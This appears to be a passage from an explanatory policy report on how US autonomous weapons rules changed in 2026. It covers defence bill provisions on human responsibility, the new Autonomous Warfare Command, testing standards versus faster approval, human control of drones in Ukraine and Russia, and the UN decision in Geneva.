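The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision meant to keep people in authority over lethal force. But a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody individually approved, so the phrase alone wouldn't require an operator to approve each attack.

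The House of Representatives' draft is less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the Pentagon a year after the bill became law to update its policy and identify in it who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate draft doesn't directly address the waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. In July 2026 both texts were still committee drafts under negotiation, and neither bound the Pentagon.

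### An Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's new command would unite the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the announcement on 30 September. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, writes that the main reason for the command is that the purchasing system isn't keeping up with technology.

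An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December about giving the command purchasing powers like those of an armed service, and to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Creating a new unified command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

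Those powers matter for safety because the command could buy weapons as well as direct their use. Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services, the special operations command and the defence agencies responsible for testing weapons and submitting them for senior review. It predates the new command and doesn't name it. Its approval rules would still apply because it covers the whole department, but an update should specify who tests the weapons the command buys.

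### Faster approval and lower standards

Officials can approve weapons faster without lowering the standard. Suppose they want 95% confidence that a gun's software makes fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000. They need about 3,000 simulated attacks without a mistake, which takes 60 days at 50 a day. Three test ranges working at the same time could finish in 20 days and provide nearly the same evidence, although the shorter trial may miss flaws that appear only in unusual weather. If officials instead use a single range and stop after 20 days, they have only 1,000 attacks. Even if the software made no mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in 330, which is three times the limit in the written requirement.

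The same distinction can be applied to the main clauses of the directive when a revision appears.

| Clause | Faster approval | Lower standard |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | A deadline for each decision | Fewer reviews or wider exemptions |
| Realistic testing | More ranges and testers | Fewer trials for the same approval |
| Retesting after changes | Automated checks for small updates | No checks before crews install updates |
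| Waiver for urgent need | A quicker answer | A waiver that also covers testing |

Retesting will be the hardest to speed up. If a maker updates its software every two weeks and each update needs a 60-day trial, the testers can never catch up. The directive already allows tailored tests and encourages simulation. Nathan Wood argues that reliability depends on the setting and the crew, and *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses how to adapt weapons reviews to fast-changing technology.

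Most of the Pentagon's changes in 2026 affected the speed of approval. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in July. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that aimed to reform the slow process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Supervised guns that protect bases from drones were already exempt from the senior review, so buying them faster doesn't weaken that review.

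The best evidence of lower standards is the proposed cut to the office of the director of operational testing, who decides how much retesting a weapon needs. If the office could examine all 30 systems submitted in a year, a two-thirds cut might leave it able to examine ten. If the number of systems also tripled to 90, it could examine one in nine. CSIS reports that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, about 240 times the group's initial budget of $225 million. Congress can change both the proposed cut and the funding request.

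The evidence up to early December shows that autonomous weapons are being approved faster, but not that the written standard for them has been lowered. It also shows a serious risk that the Pentagon will buy far more of these weapons than its testers can examine.

### Human control in Ukraine and Russia

Ukrainian officers say that a person decides when a ground robot fires, and the guidelines for Ukraine's forces recommend human control over both the target and the timing. In both armies, a person usually makes the decision in drone strikes too. CSIS says a typical mission needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. A single FPV drone can require three to six people, which gives both armies a reason to automate more of the work.

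Ukraine already lets software finish some attacks that people begin. In Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets. Just Security reports that the drones could keep adjusting course after losing the signal and could detonate by themselves on impact. A ground robot carrying explosives could work similarly if its operator chose a bunker before jamming cut the link. Nobody could then call off the attack if the soldiers inside surrendered, as Russian soldiers did to a robot in July 2025.

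Russia's policy is harder to establish than Ukraine's, and the main evidence of greater autonomy is an aircraft, the V2U attack drone. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia deployed this autonomous drone in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS first describes the V2U as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, which it says nobody has yet fielded, but later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Russia may well be more willing than Ukraine to let software choose targets, but the V2U is weak evidence about Russia's ground robots, which mostly carry supplies.

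### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

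The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The US government doesn't support a ban on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That is plausible for a weapon that recognises tanks or radars, but much less so for a gun that has to tell a farmer from a soldier.

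The UN forum works by consensus, so either country could block the final text. If the experts use their full two years, they will finish in late 2028. If the Pentagon keeps to the schedule in NSPM-11, it will have updated its directive and reviewed it twice by then.
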